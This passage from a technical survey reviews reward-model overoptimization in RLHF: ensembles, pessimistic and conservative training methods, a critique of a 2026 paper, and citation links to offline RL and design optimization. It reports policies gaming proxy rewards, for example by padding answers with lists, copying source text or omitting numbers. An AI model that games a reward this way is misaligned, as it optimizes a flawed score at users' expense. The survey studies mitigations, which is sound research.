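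In policy training, the larger model's score fell in some runs while the training objective kept improving. This happened most often with single reward models, often with finetune ensembles, and with pretrain ensembles only when their members were the smallest models. But the larger model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Evaluation by PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those comparisons, showed more overoptimization.

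Eisenstein and colleagues then found five changes in the policy's answers that no ensemble had stopped. The assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparison data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the post. News summaries, which the reward model scored for factual consistency, became shorter and left out numbers. Leaving out detail makes a summary less likely to contradict its source. Combining the scores of the pretrain ensembles' members did not help because the members mostly drifted in the same direction.

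Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. The noise-only example from the first section shows the effect of such shared errors. In that example, the true score and the reward model's error both have a variance of 1, and best-of-1,000 with one reward model yields a true score of 2.29. Averaging five reward models with independent errors raises it to 2.96. If the five models share half of the error variance, the result is 2.56, and if they share 90%, it is 2.34. Adding models does not remove the shared error, so with half of the variance shared, even an unlimited number of reward models would reach only 2.65.

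Pretrain ensembles take a lot of compute because each member needs its own pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues note that later work made ensembles more efficient by training small add-on weights or by averaging the members' weights into one network, but only for members that share their pretraining.

### A comparison that the best-fitting reward model takes too seriously

Ensembles estimate uncertainty by experiment, whereas *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) calculates it under simplifying assumptions. Each answer has a known list of features φ, such as the activations in a language model's last layer, and the answer's true score is a weighted sum of them. Ordinary reward model training corresponds to maximum likelihood, which picks the weights θ̂ that make the labellers' choices most probable. The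 paper proves that a policy that picks the top-scoring answer under those weights can fail no matter how many comparisons are used to fit them.

Their counterexample has four answers and three features, the third of which is zero for every answer. The first feature has a true weight of −1 and the second 0.1, which makes answer 4 the best. Nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. Only one comparison, between answers 2 and 3, gives information about the first feature. Answer 3 is better by 1 point, but under the usual model of labelling, the labeller has a 27% chance of picking answer 2.

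When that happens, the data contain no evidence against a large positive weight on the first feature, so maximum likelihood raises the weight until it reaches about 1.36, where Zhu and colleagues' limit on the overall size of the weights stops it. The table shows the result for 1,000 comparisons, assuming the other 999 give the second weight correctly.

| Answer | Features | True score | Fitted score | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
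|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | 2.00 | −0.54 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | −1.0 | 1.36 | 2.00 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The fitted scores favour answer 1, which is one point worse than answer 4. Since this happens 27% of the time, the expected loss is about 0.27, and more comparisons of answers 1 and 2 do not reduce it. The theorem's lower bound on the loss is 0.1.

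The pessimistic version considers every set of weights that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best one, and scores each answer by the lowest value that any of them gives. For this model, the result is the fitted score minus a penalty:

θ̂ᵀφ − c · √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons, and Σ measures how much the compared answers differed in each feature. The penalty is large for features that the comparisons barely tested. With the table's illustrative value of c = 2, the pessimistic scores favour answer 4. If c were above about 3.2, they would favour answer 3, which is only 0.1 worse. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss of the pessimistic rule shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when the comparisons cover the features of the best answer, and that in the worst case no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

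Answer 1 appears in 999 of the 1,000 comparisons, and answer 4 appears in none, so a rule that favours answers common in the data would choose the wrong one. Answer 4 is safe because the comparisons of answers 1 and 2 measured its only feature. Comparisons measure differences, so an answer can appear often in the data while its score relative to the alternatives is almost unknown. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF is a practical form of pessimism, but if the reference policy often writes answer 1, the penalty does nothing to discourage it.

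The calculation works only when the reward model is linear in fixed features. For nonlinear models such as neural networks, Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error of the fitted weights includes a term that does not vanish as the data grow. They leave open how to remove this term and point to approximations such as conservative Q-learning.

### Training against the worst reward model

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a form of pessimism that fits into ordinary training. For each policy π, they imagine an opponent who picks the reward model. The opponent wants to make the policy look bad but also has to explain the labellers' choices. The method returns the policy with the best result against this opponent:

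max over π, min over r: η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)) + L(r)

L(r) is the usual reward model loss on the comparisons, λ is the penalty per nat, and η is the weight the opponent's objective puts on lowering the policy's score. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so the formula subtracts the average score of a baseline policy. In the experiments, the baseline is the distribution of answers that labellers preferred.

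Nobody could search over all reward models for every candidate policy, but the problem simplifies in three steps. Under certain conditions on the set of reward models, the maximum and the minimum can change places without changing the solution. The inner problem is then to find the best policy for a given r, and DPO already rests on its exact solution. Finally, as in DPO, one can write r in terms of its best policy. This leaves a single loss:

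DPO loss + η · λ · E_base[−log π(y)]

The second part is the ordinary loss for training a model to imitate examples, so optimizing against the worst reward model amounts to running DPO while also training the policy to write the preferred answers. Liu and colleagues call this regularized preference optimization (RPO).

They illustrate it with an example much like Rafailov and colleagues', in which a labeller preferred answer A to B and never saw C, the worst of the three. DPO's loss does not determine how probability is split between A and C, whereas the imitation term moves all of it to A. DPO already contains a KL penalty, but changing its strength only rescales each comparison's update to the policy, while the imitation term changes the update's direction.

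Liu and colleagues trained two language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, using both DPO and RPO. GPT-4 compared the answers to 150 test prompts and preferred RPO's in 56% of cases for one model and 54% for the other. With so few prompts, one standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result is clear evidence of an improvement. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that compares answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length, one model's win rate was 21.2% with DPO and 23.3% with RPO, and the other's was 15.4% with DPO and 15.5% with RPO. RPO's lead in every comparison is some evidence that it helps, but the margins are small.

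Their direct evidence about overoptimization is even weaker. They track the probability that the policy gives to the preferred answers, which falls much less during RPO training than during DPO training. But RPO's extra term rewards the policy for keeping this probability high, so the difference would appear whether or not the answers improved. To show that RPO prevents overoptimization, they would need to measure the true score throughout training, as Rafailov and colleagues did for DPO.

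The guarantee is also too loose to be useful with realistic numbers. Liu and colleagues prove that the method's loss relative to any policy covered by the data shrinks as 1/√N with N comparisons. The proof does not assume that the reward is linear. But the bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of possible scores. If R is 5, a labeller would pick the best answer over the worst 99.3% of the time. With 60,000 comparisons, the upper bound on the loss at 95% confidence is then at least about 97, even though the loss cannot exceed 5.

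### Penalizing large changes and unfamiliar answers

Chi-squared preference optimization, which Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes DPO more conservative by changing an answer's implied score from λ log z to λ(z + log z), where z is how many times more likely the answer is under the trained policy than under the reference policy. Suppose the comparisons favour one answer over another by 10λ, and the other's probability has not changed. DPO would then make the favoured answer about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the new method about 9 times.

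The name refers to the chi-squared divergence, which this function adds to the KL penalty in the underlying objective. Huang and colleagues prove that the method learns a policy that does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, the same type of guarantee that Jin and colleagues obtained for pessimism in offline reinforcement learning. Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment suggests more modest practical gains. Neither penalty depends on where the reward model is accurate.

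Dai and colleagues' behaviour-supported policy optimization (2025) does depend on it. It uses the token-by-token test of support from the previous section. During policy training, the algorithm estimates the value of each possible next token, assigning the lowest value to every unsupported token and leaving the values of supported tokens unchanged. The policy learns to avoid unfamiliar answers without losing reward for familiar ones. Dai and colleagues prove that training steadily improves the policy until it is the best policy that produces only supported answers, and they report less overoptimization than with the methods they compared it to.

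Conservative methods target errors that come from missing data, but they don't remove errors on familiar answers. Lists made up 8% of the answers in Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison data, so a rule that limits the policy to answers covered by the data would allow lists even if the reward model overrates them. If the reference policy writes lists as often, a KL penalty hardly restricts them either. Conservative methods can also exclude good answers, as in Zhu and colleagues' example, where the best answer never appears in the data.

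### Keeping designs both valid and well tested

A method from offline MBO treats these two kinds of distance separately. *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao et al., 2024) starts from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a design in many small steps. The model was trained on a large collection of valid designs, such as natural DNA sequences, most of which nobody has tested for the property of interest. A smaller dataset contains designs with test results. The diffusion model corresponds to the reference policy in RLHF, and the tested designs correspond to the comparison data.

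Their method, BRAID, fits a surrogate f̂ to the tested designs and fine-tunes the generator to maximize

E_p[f̂(x) − g(x)] − α · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where p₀ is the original generator, p is the fine-tuned one, and α is the price per nat. The term g(x) estimates how far the surrogate could be wrong about design x. For a Gaussian process, g comes from the variance of the prediction. For neural networks, Uehara and colleagues suggest training several surrogates on resampled data and using the lowest prediction as f̂ − g.

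The ideal solution gives each design a probability proportional to p₀(x) · exp((f̂(x) − g(x))/α). The next table shows this calculation for three invented designs with α = 0.1.

| Design | p₀ | f̂ | g | f̂ − g | Weight with the KL penalty only | Weight with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and well tested | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Valid but unlike the tested designs | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 81 | 0.2 |
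| Invalid | 0.000000001 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.000008 | 0.000003 |

With the KL penalty alone, the generator favours the valid but untested design by a factor of 20, based on a prediction that may be wrong. With the uncertainty penalty alone, the invalid design scores highest because g is small there. The first design scores highest only with both penalties. Coste and colleagues also needed both an ensemble and a KL penalty to stop overoptimization under PPO, although answers that are unlikely under the reference policy are not invalid in the way that an impossible protein is.

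Uehara and colleagues tested the method on DNA and RNA sequences and on images, and report that it can produce designs better than the best in the dataset, which a method that only imitated the data would not do. They also derive a guarantee, which requires g(x) to be at least as large as the surrogate's error on every valid design. MOPO's guarantee has the same requirement, and ensembles of neural networks do not ensure that it is met. It fails when reward models agree on a mistaken score, as they did for Eisenstein and colleagues' list-writing assistants, because g is then small where the error is large.

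### Does conservative training make later reward hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution in one stage of training can backfire in the next. They trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, by DPO at three strengths of the KL constraint, λ = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems against an ensemble of three smaller reward models. The proxy score was the ensemble's average, and the true score was the share of problems solved correctly.

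At each step of the second stage, they divided the proxy score and the true score by their starting values and took the difference, which they call the Goodhart gap. They summed the positive gaps to measure the total damage from reward hacking, which was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

They argue that conservative training narrows the range of the policy's answers, which pushes those answers outside the reward models' training data, where the reward models disagree and the policy exploits the disagreement. Their own measurements contradict or barely support most of these steps.

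| Measurement | λ = 0.31 | λ = 1.00 | λ = 2.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total damage | 31.1 | 43.0 | 145.8 |
| Entropy of the policy's answers after DPO | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| Distance of the answers from the reward models' training data | 0.175 | in between | 0.163 |
| Disagreement among the reward models | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.09 |

Entropy, which measures how varied the answers are, hardly differed between the three versions. During the second stage, it rose slightly for the most conservative policy and fell slightly for the least conservative one. Sahoo and colleagues state that entropy falls as λ rises, but the proof in their appendix derives the opposite. The appendix result is more natural, since a large penalty per nat keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small one lets it concentrate on a few high-scoring answers.

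The most conservative policy's answers were the closest to the training data, which contradicts the chain. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this in the abstract and where they report the measurement, and propose that low diversity and disagreement interact in some other way. Yet their discussion and conclusion still describe the answers as moving out of the training distribution. Disagreement did rise with λ, but only from 2.03 to 2.09 between the last two versions, while the damage more than tripled.

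The damage figures are doubtful too. The gap in the least conservative run falls to about −3 million. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the run probably started with an accuracy of zero. Sahoo and colleagues add about 0.00000012 to each starting value to avoid dividing by zero, and dividing an accuracy of 0.36 by this constant gives 3 million. If so, any later step in that run with even one correct answer counts as undamaged, and the figure of 31.1 is far too low to compare with the others. A negative gap also means that the true score has grown more than the proxy, relative to their starting values, but Sahoo and colleagues interpret it as the proxy overestimating the true score.

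The design has further weaknesses. The KL penalty in the second stage is proportional to the same λ, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of conservative offline training from that of a stronger penalty later. The reward models were trained on general chat data, and there is no evidence that they could judge mathematics answers. The experiment uses only three settings of λ, and three unrelated numbers would be in rising order by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues concede that three points cannot support the power law they fit to the damage, but they still use it to derive a "safe" upper limit of 1.08 for λ.

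Dai and colleagues' comparison of supported and unsupported answers showed that starting near a reference policy does not guarantee that a reward model will be accurate there, so their hypothesis could still be right. Testing it would require several runs at each of many values of λ, the same second-stage penalty throughout, and a record of accuracy at every step.

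## Did research on RLHF draw on the earlier work?

RLHF research drew on some earlier fields more than others. In 2023, a year after Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization, RLHF researchers adopted the principle of pessimism from offline reinforcement learning and an uncertainty penalty from model-based offline reinforcement learning. They had named adversarial robustness as a related field years earlier, but made little use of it until 2025. Offline MBO has the most similar problem, but none of the main overoptimization papers compared below cites it.

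### What the papers cite

The table covers five papers on overoptimization or pessimism in RLHF and one offline MBO paper, by Uehara and colleagues, that fine-tunes a generator of designs much as RLHF fine-tunes a language model. "Yes" means the paper cites at least one work from the field. For the paper by Zhu and colleagues, the entries describe the introduction and related-work discussion.

| Paper | Year | Offline MBO | Offline reinforcement learning | Model-based reinforcement learning | Adversarial robustness |
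|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 2022 | no | no | no | yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2023 | not discussed | yes | not discussed | not discussed |
| Coste and colleagues | 2023 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | 2023 | no | no | no | no |
| Liu and colleagues | 2024 | no | yes | yes, theory only | no |
| Uehara and colleagues | 2024 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 borrow from a neighbouring field. The next table lists only what they borrow, and they may also cite other fields.

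| Paper | Year | Its own field | What it takes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 2025 | RLHF | the support constraint, from offline reinforcement learning |
| Bukharin and colleagues | 2025 | RLHF | adversarial training, from work on classifiers |
| Kim and colleagues | 2025 | offline MBO | the term "reward hacking", from alignment research |
| *RENEW* | 2026 | model-based reinforcement learning | the loss that trains reward models |

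Reference lists are weak evidence of whether researchers knew about earlier work or drew on it. Eisenstein and colleagues cite no work on offline reinforcement learning, but this does not show they were unaware of it, since they cite Zhu and colleagues, whose whole argument rests on it. Papers can also cite work without drawing on it. Gao and colleagues mention quantilizers in one sentence on ways to reduce overoptimization, but their experiments do not test them. Conferences also limit the length of papers, and researchers often write the discussion of related work after finishing their experiments.

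Dates are firmer evidence, because nobody can borrow from a paper that does not exist yet. Matching formulas are too, although both groups may have taken the formula from a common source. The sample is also small, covering only papers that deal directly with overoptimization, and a search of the whole RLHF literature might well find a citation of offline MBO.

### Offline reinforcement learning: pessimism arrives by two routes

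RLHF research borrowed most clearly from offline reinforcement learning. In January 2023, Zhu and colleagues published a theory that they presented as a connection between the two fields. They noted that offline reinforcement learning data include a numerical reward for each action, whereas RLHF labellers indicate only which answers are better than others, so they had to rebuild the pessimistic penalty around differences between answers. For practical use, they pointed to regularization during policy training, as in InstructGPT, and to existing offline algorithms, including conservative Q-learning.

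Other theorists extended this work during 2023. As Liu and colleagues describe it, some subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from an estimated reward model, while others searched for the most pessimistic reward model that still fitted the comparisons. Nobody can carry out either approach exactly for a large language model. Liu and colleagues contributed a version that reduces to a simple training loss. They cite sixteen papers on pessimism in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, including six that one or more of them co-wrote. They say that their techniques are new and different from that work, which is fair for the derivation, but the principle is the same.

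In their October 2023 paper, Coste and colleagues credit the variance penalty to three sources: MOPO, which reduces the reward where a learned simulator is uncertain; uncertainty-weighted actor-critic, an offline method without a simulator; and a method for imitating experts that penalizes disagreement within an ensemble. They borrowed the form of MOPO's penalty, a reward minus a multiple of an uncertainty estimate, but used a different estimate. MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any one network predicts, while they use the variance between the networks' scores. MOPO's guarantee does not apply to their method because it concerns a simulator's errors.

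The two routes were largely separate at first. Coste and colleagues do not cite Zhu and colleagues, whose paper had appeared nine months earlier, or any of the theorems on pessimism. Liu and colleagues cite the theorems at length but not MOPO or conservative Q-learning. They do cite Coste and colleagues' paper as one of several practical attempts to reduce overoptimization.

### People who worked in both fields

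Several researchers who built conservative methods for robots, games or designs later worked on learning from preferences or on fine-tuning generative models, and they may also have brought ideas from the earlier work.

| Researcher | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Stefano Ermon | MOPO (2020) | direct preference optimization (2023) |
| Chelsea Finn | MOPO (2020) | direct preference optimization (2023) |
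| Rafael Rafailov | COMBO (2021) | direct preference optimization (2023) |
| Aviral Kumar | conservative Q-learning (2020), conservative objective models (2021) | preference training of language models (2024) |
| Sergey Levine | the same two methods as Kumar, and MOPO (2020) | conservative fine-tuning of diffusion models (2024) |
| Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao | coverage and pessimism in offline reinforcement learning (2021) | pessimistic reward learning from comparisons (2023) |
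| Zhaoran Wang | the 2021 proof that pessimism is efficient | regularized preference optimization (2024) |
| Masatoshi Uehara | pessimism with learned simulators (2021) | offline learning from preferences (2023), conservative fine-tuning of diffusion models (2024) |

Kumar's entry refers to *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), which he wrote with Rafailov, Ermon, Finn and others. The title uses reinforcement learning terms. "On-policy" data come from the policy being trained, and "suboptimal" data come from a policy worse than the best.

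There is strong evidence that theorists drew on the earlier work. In 2021, Zhu and Jiao helped prove that a pessimistic rule only needs logged data that covers the best policy's choices. Two years later, they proved a similar result for comparison data. Wang also worked on both topics, with three years between the papers.

The shared authorship of MOPO and direct preference optimization (DPO) is much weaker evidence of influence. Ermon and Finn worked on both and knew how to penalize a learned model for uncertainty, which is the main safeguard in offline reinforcement learning. Yet the original DPO has only a KL penalty and does not estimate uncertainty. Liu and colleagues added their pessimistic term to DPO a year later. By then, Rafailov and colleagues, including Finn, had measured overoptimization in DPO itself.

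### Where the KL penalty came from

RLHF's oldest conservative device is the KL penalty, which predates all the pessimistic methods above. Natasha Jaques and colleagues used it in 2017 in *Sequence Tutor*, whose subtitle includes the phrases "conservative fine-tuning" and "KL-control". They first trained a recurrent network, which produces a sequence one symbol at a time, to imitate existing melodies or molecules. They then improved it with reinforcement learning, penalizing it for moving away from the imitation. KL control comes from control theory, where the penalty for steering a system is the KL divergence between its steered and its natural behaviour.

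Jaques and colleagues applied the penalty to dialogue in 2019, using a fixed collection of conversations. This was offline reinforcement learning on language, several years before Zhu and colleagues connected the two fields. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* introduced the penalty into training on human comparisons the same year. It uses the same formula for the same reason, to keep the text natural while the reward rises. The penalty was therefore more likely borrowed from the 2017 work than invented separately, though the formula is simple enough that two groups could have reached it independently.

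RLHF cannot have taken its KL penalty from MOPO (2020), conservative Q-learning (2020) or conservative objective models (2021), because they came later. In offline reinforcement learning, Wu, Tucker and Nachum published a method in 2019 that penalizes a policy for departing from the logged behaviour. The two fields therefore arrived at nearly the same penalty at nearly the same time.

RLHF researchers also explained the KL penalty differently. Gao and colleagues refer to a 2022 argument by Korbak, Perez and Buckley that RLHF with a KL penalty amounts to Bayesian inference. The reference policy is the prior, which represents how plausible each answer is before the reward is considered. This explanation doesn't involve errors in the reward model. The penalty was not interpreted as pessimism until 2023, when Zhu and colleagues presented it as one way to carry out their pessimism principle. RLHF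 thus had a conservative method before it had a theory that justified the method as conservative, which may explain why the penalty targets the reward model's errors imperfectly.

### Model-based reinforcement learning and the reward model ensemble

RLHF research drew on only part of the earlier work on learned simulators. Coste and colleagues discuss how model-based methods use ensembles of these simulators to recognize unfamiliar states, and cite the ensemble planner of Chua and colleagues. They do not cite *World Models* or the work on short rollouts and the bound that justifies them. This omission probably mattered little, because errors do not compound over steps in a single answer.

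Coste and colleagues credit their other two rules, the mean and the minimum of an ensemble, to textbooks on numerical optimization. Taking the minimum guards against the worst of several possible objectives, as engineers have long done without neural networks.

Research on reward model ensembles could also develop without drawing on offline or model-based reinforcement learning, as it did in the work of Eisenstein and colleagues. They explain disagreement between reward models as "underspecification", a term from a 2022 paper by Alex D'Amour and others for a training procedure that produces models which perform alike on familiar data and differently elsewhere. D'Amour is also one of their co-authors. They took the idea of using ensembles to estimate uncertainty from general machine learning, chiefly from a 2017 paper on deep ensembles by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, which Coste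 and colleagues also cite.

The closest predecessor to the work of Eisenstein and colleagues came from alignment research. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving trained ensembles of reward models to choose which comparisons people should label. The ensembles did not help, and Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining each member separately. Their main experimental idea therefore came from a failure in their own field, and they reached the familiar problem of shared errors without help from research on simulators.

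### Adversarial robustness: named early, used late

Alignment researchers knew about adversarial examples from the start. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recommended adversarial training for learned rewards. John Schulman co-wrote both that paper and the 2022 study of overoptimization. In the 2022 study, Gao and colleagues cite research on attacks against agents, graphs and text, a survey of defences, and several methods for making networks more robust.

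Research on RLHF made the connection only in discussions of related work. Gao and colleagues do not cite the papers by Goodfellow and colleagues or Mądry and colleagues that established adversarial training, and they list robust reward models as a subject for future research. Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues and Liu and colleagues cite no work on attacks against classifiers. The one "adversarial" item in Eisenstein and colleagues' reference list is a dataset of sentence pairs, which they used to train the reward model for factual summaries. In Liu and colleagues' title, "adversarial" refers to an imagined opponent who picks a reward model, not one who alters an input.

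Bukharin and colleagues carried out the 2016 paper's recommendation nine years later. Others may have tried in between, but among the fields whose work is discussed here, adversarial robustness went the longest from first being acknowledged to having its main method fully tested on reward models.

### What alignment researchers developed themselves

Quantilizers are the best example of a conservative method that came from AI safety research itself. MIRI announced them in 2015, before conservative Q-learning, MOPO or conservative objective models existed. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues studied corrupted reward channels, where the reward an agent sees is wrong in some situations. One of their remedies was to make the agent's choice partly random, so that it would not always seek the state with the highest, and possibly corrupted, reward. Gao and colleagues cite both works as general approaches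 to overoptimization.

Later RLHF papers did not use quantilizers, and Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues do not cite them. Yet developers could easily turn best-of-n into an approximate quantilizer by returning one of the ten best answers out of 100 at random. The more recent papers instead used methods that change the reward estimate, perhaps because these can also be used during policy training.

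Alignment researchers also worked on the gap between the labels and what people really want, a problem that the conservative methods in the other fields mostly leave aside. Gao and colleagues describe one approach, recursive reward modelling, which dates from 2018. It uses AI assistants trained on easier tasks to help people judge answers to harder ones. Gao and colleagues also note that it has theoretical limits, so they do not present it as a solution.

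### Offline model-based optimization: the same ideas, reached separately

Gao and colleagues begin their paper by saying that overoptimization arises with learned objectives "such as discriminators and reward models". A discriminator is a network that learns to tell real data from generated data. They therefore saw the problem as wider than RLHF, but their paper does not mention the surrogates that engineers use to search for proteins and materials. The other RLHF papers whose reference lists are in the table do not cite work on these surrogates either. The two fields have still arrived at some of the same formulas.

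Liu and colleagues' method is one case. The KL term in their objective does not depend on the reward model r, so the imagined opponent can ignore it when picking r. What remains has the same form as the loss with which conservative objective models train their surrogate f̂:

surrogate: fit to the test results + γ · (E_μ[f̂] − E_D[f̂])

reward model: fit to the comparisons + η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r])

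Here μ is the distribution of designs that the search finds, D is the dataset, π is the trained policy, and the baseline is the distribution of preferred answers. Both objectives lower scores on the outputs of the search or policy and raise them on the data. Liu and colleagues cite neither conservative objective models nor conservative Q-learning, from which those models took their loss. They reached the formula through the theory of pessimism, so the resemblance comes from a shared origin in offline reinforcement learning.

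The RLHF version also avoids a search that the original needs. Conservative objective models have to find overrated designs again each time the surrogate changes, but Liu and colleagues can skip this step because the best policy under a KL penalty has a known formula. The extra term in their loss is a quantity that DPO already calculates, so it adds no computation. Researchers in offline MBO could avoid the search in the same way when they have a generative model of designs to serve as the reference.

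A second match is between quantilizers and conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS), whose target is p₀(x) · P(f̂(x) ≥ h), with p₀ a model of the existing designs and h a threshold. Suppose that the surrogate makes a single prediction for each design, with no uncertainty. The second factor is then 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. If a fraction q of the designs from p₀ lie above h, rescaling gives

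p₀(x)/q for designs above the threshold, and 0 for the others

This is exactly the distribution of a quantilizer, but quantilizers use it to cap the harm from hidden costs, while CbAS uses it to keep designs realistic. Gao and colleagues cite the quantilizer paper and Uehara and colleagues cite the CbAS paper, but neither group cites both or mentions the resemblance. This is consistent with independent discovery.

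The lack of contact led to duplicated work on reward model ensembles. By 2022, Trabucco and colleagues had published comparisons on design tasks where the mean of five surrogates did about as well as the minimum, and both did badly on the four-legged Ant robot. An RLHF researcher who knew these results would have had reason to doubt that taking the minimum adds much, and to expect trouble from errors that all members share. Eisenstein and colleagues found both effects in language models in late 2023, after pretraining 15 models.

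Other methods from offline MBO, such as autofocusing, have no counterpart in these RLHF papers. The RLHF equivalent of autofocusing would be to reweight the human comparisons towards answers that the current policy is likely to write. Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues and Liu and colleagues do not cite autofocusing. Its absence may matter little, given its weak results on *Design-Bench*. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend a related statistical idea, prediction intervals that remain valid when the data shift, so reweighting may still be adopted for reward models by way of statistics.

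### Traffic in the other direction

Since 2024, offline MBO researchers have drawn on RLHF more than RLHF researchers have drawn on offline MBO. Uehara and colleagues call their surrogate a reward model and describe its failure as overoptimization. They cite InstructGPT and Llama 2 as examples of fine-tuning on human feedback, along with two theoretical papers on pessimistic learning from preferences. They use the same word for the failure as Gao and colleagues but do not cite them, so the term evidently spread more widely than Gao and colleagues' measurements.

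Their immediate inspiration was work that fine-tunes image generators with reinforcement learning. Levine and Michael Janner co-wrote one of the papers they name, from 2023, and Janner was also the lead author of the work on short rollouts in learned simulators. Ideas from robotics therefore reached design partly through image generation, and several of the same people were involved at each stage.

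In a 2025 review, Kim and colleagues take the term "reward hacking" from a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues and rename it "objective hacking" for designs. David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, also worked with Coste on the first study of reward model ensembles as a defense against overoptimization. The review lists language model alignment and AI safety among the future applications of offline MBO, and its abstract mentions the safe control of superintelligent systems. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning and a prominent voice on AI risk, co-wrote the review.

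Model-based reinforcement learning has gone further and borrowed a method from RLHF. *RENEW* repairs a simulator with the loss that RLHF developers use for reward models, so the repair depends on labellers' judgment, as RLHF does. Coste and colleagues' penalty was borrowed in the opposite direction.
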